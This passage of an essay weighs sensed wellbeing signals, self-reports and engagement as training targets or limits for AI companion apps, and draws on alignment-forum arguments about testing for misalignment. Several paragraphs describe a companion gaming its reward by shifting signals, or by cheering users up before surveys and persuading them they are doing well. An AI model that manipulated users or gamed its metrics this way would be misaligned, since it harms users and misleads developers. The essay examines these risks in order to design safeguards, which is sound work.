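The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* makes a related argument about testing AI systems for bad goals. Suppose only 10% of training methods produce a well-behaved system, and a test gives the right answer 90% of the time. If developers train a system to pass the test, it may learn to pass without becoming better behaved, so the chance that it is well behaved stays near 10%. If they instead discard systems that fail and start again with another method, 9 of the 10 well-behaved systems and 9 of the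 90 badly behaved ones in every 100 pass, so a system that passes has a 50% chance of being well behaved.

The post acknowledges that a poor test helps much less. If 1% of systems are good and good ones are only twice as likely to pass, only about 2% of those that pass will be good. Sensed signals are closer to a poor test.

A limit also leaves some incentive to distort the signal. A version that keeps people awake for an extra half hour could still pass if it also got them to leave their phones in another room. A developer who tests hundreds of versions, and designs each new one after seeing which passed, will gradually select for such combinations. If training includes a penalty for crossing the limit, it also favors companions that move the signal whenever it gets close. Meta's ceiling on its win rate has the same weakness, though it is still better than no ceiling.

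*when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, argues that some measures are more useful for training than for evaluation, and that developers can only measure reliably with those they leave out of training. For a companion, this is a good reason to leave out sensed signals. Developers can train directly on self-reports, and a sensed signal that nobody has optimized might reveal a problem that the self-reports miss.

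Crossing the limit should lead to a review that includes asking the affected users questions, rather than to automatic rejection of the change. In the study by Calvert and colleagues, for example, a strict limit on time at home or screen time could have blocked a change that was good for people.

Developers should set a separate limit for missing data. Spotify checks whether the two groups in a test have the expected sizes, because a mismatch suggests a problem. If more users of the new version than of the old one stop supplying sensor data, the developer should find out why before trusting the average for those who remain.

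### Self-report as the target

If a sensed signal is only a model's estimate of a questionnaire score, the obvious alternative is to optimize the score itself. Questionnaires can cover loneliness and life satisfaction, which phones detect poorly or not at all. They also let users report feeling worse, whatever the phone records.

But people get tired of answering questions. Volunteers in the StayWell trial skipped many of their daily mood questions, and ordinary users would probably skip more. Those who stop answering may be the ones who feel worst, or the ones too busy enjoying themselves to reply.

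Self-reports are also easier than sleep to influence through conversation. Users who are fond of a companion may not want to disappoint it, and a companion trained on their answers could learn to cheer them up just before each survey or persuade them that they are doing well. Similarly, Sigerson and colleagues explain that even if engagement after seven days has predicted engagement after 60, a team can raise the early figure by sending a notification every seven days, without making anyone more likely to stay.

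The developer could reduce the pressure by sending questions outside the chat, at random times, and asking about the user's life rather than the companion. It could also withhold individual answers from the companion and follow up with some users months later. These precautions wouldn't remove the pressure completely, because a companion can change how people judge their own lives.

A mixed target uses occasional self-reports and lets sensing fill the gaps. Between questionnaires, the estimate is

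current estimate = last self-report + w × (prediction now − prediction at the last self-report)

where w reflects how closely changes in the predictions have followed changes in people's answers. Suppose Anna reports a PHQ-8 score of 8, and over the next two weeks her predicted score falls from 9 to 7. With w at 0.2, her estimated score falls to 7.6 and the companion earns a provisional reward of 0.4. Two weeks later she reports 8 again, and the companion loses the 0.4.

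Over the whole month, the reward depends only on Anna's two answers, so the companion gains nothing by moving the signal, provided she answers the second questionnaire and training gives early and late rewards equal weight. If a user stops answering, the companion again has an incentive to move the signal, so the developer should cancel that user's provisional rewards. The developer also has to keep re-estimating w, because the relation may weaken once the companion starts acting on it.

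The within-person correlations found so far are small, so w would be low and the sensed part would add little. A developer might reasonably decide that the gain doesn't justify collecting location data.

### Is a weak wellbeing signal better than engagement?

The best argument for a sensed target is that even a weak signal could be better than engagement, the realistic alternative. Many products already optimize engagement, but the evidence that it tracks wellbeing is very poor. In the trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, the more engaging versions had no measurable benefit for emotional health.

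In the earlier model of choosing among 100 actions, a correlation of 0.14 between the effects on the signal and on wellbeing still produces a small average gain. A correlation of zero produces no gain, and −0.14 produces a loss of the same size. If the correlation is near zero for engagement and 0.14 for the sensed signal, the sensed signal is clearly the better target.

The 0.14 comes from observational data, which is a weakness because the corresponding figure for a companion's actions could be negative. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that surrogates overstate long-term effects when an unmeasured factor influences both the surrogate and the outcome, as health and employment probably do here. Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" metric was also based on research.

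Companies would probably not stop optimizing for engagement if they adopted a sensed wellbeing target. A company that earns money from daily use would still have reasons to increase that use, and could present the sensed score as proof that heavy use is healthy. Collecting the score also means recording where people go and when they sleep, which isn't necessary for measuring engagement.

The argument is much more convincing for setting limits than for choosing a target. A company that insists on optimizing engagement could at least investigate any version that makes users sleep less, which makes sense as long as lost sleep is usually a bad sign. For choosing a target, the comparison leaves out questionnaires, which are the best option. A few hundred responses per version can detect a one-point difference in depression scores, and most companies with a popular companion could easily afford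 to collect them.

### Letting users interpret their own data

A companion can also show people their data and let them decide what it means. *Designing KRIYA* (Zhu, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that discusses steps and sleep with its user. In the morning it suggests a realistic range for the day instead of a single goal. In the evening it compares the result with that range and offers possible reasons for any surprise, such as a long meeting or bad weather. Users can also explore how a small change, such as a short walk after class, might affect the next day.

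This requires much less from the sensors. The companion needs a reasonably accurate step count but does not have to infer how the user feels, and the user can correct a wrong explanation. For example, someone who stayed in all weekend to repair a bicycle knows that staying in was not a sign of depression.

Eighteen college students tried the prototype. Their median usability rating was 76.25 out of 100, above the usual benchmark of about 68, and they rated its appropriateness at a median of 14 on a scale from 4 to 20. Several liked that it gave ranges and didn't judge them. Some trusted the explanations more when the companion presented them as guesses, and one felt uneasy when it went beyond the information it had. Others found the percentages confusing or wanted something quicker.

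The students used invented data in a single session with scripted interactions, so the study cannot show how people would react to a bad week in their own data. One participant said a low step count in an ordinary health app "feels like I let myself down", and a friendlier presentation may not always prevent that feeling. Zhu and colleagues do not claim that KRIYA changes behaviour or improves health. A developer could test whether it does by randomly giving some users access to their data through the companion and asking all users about their wellbeing some months later.
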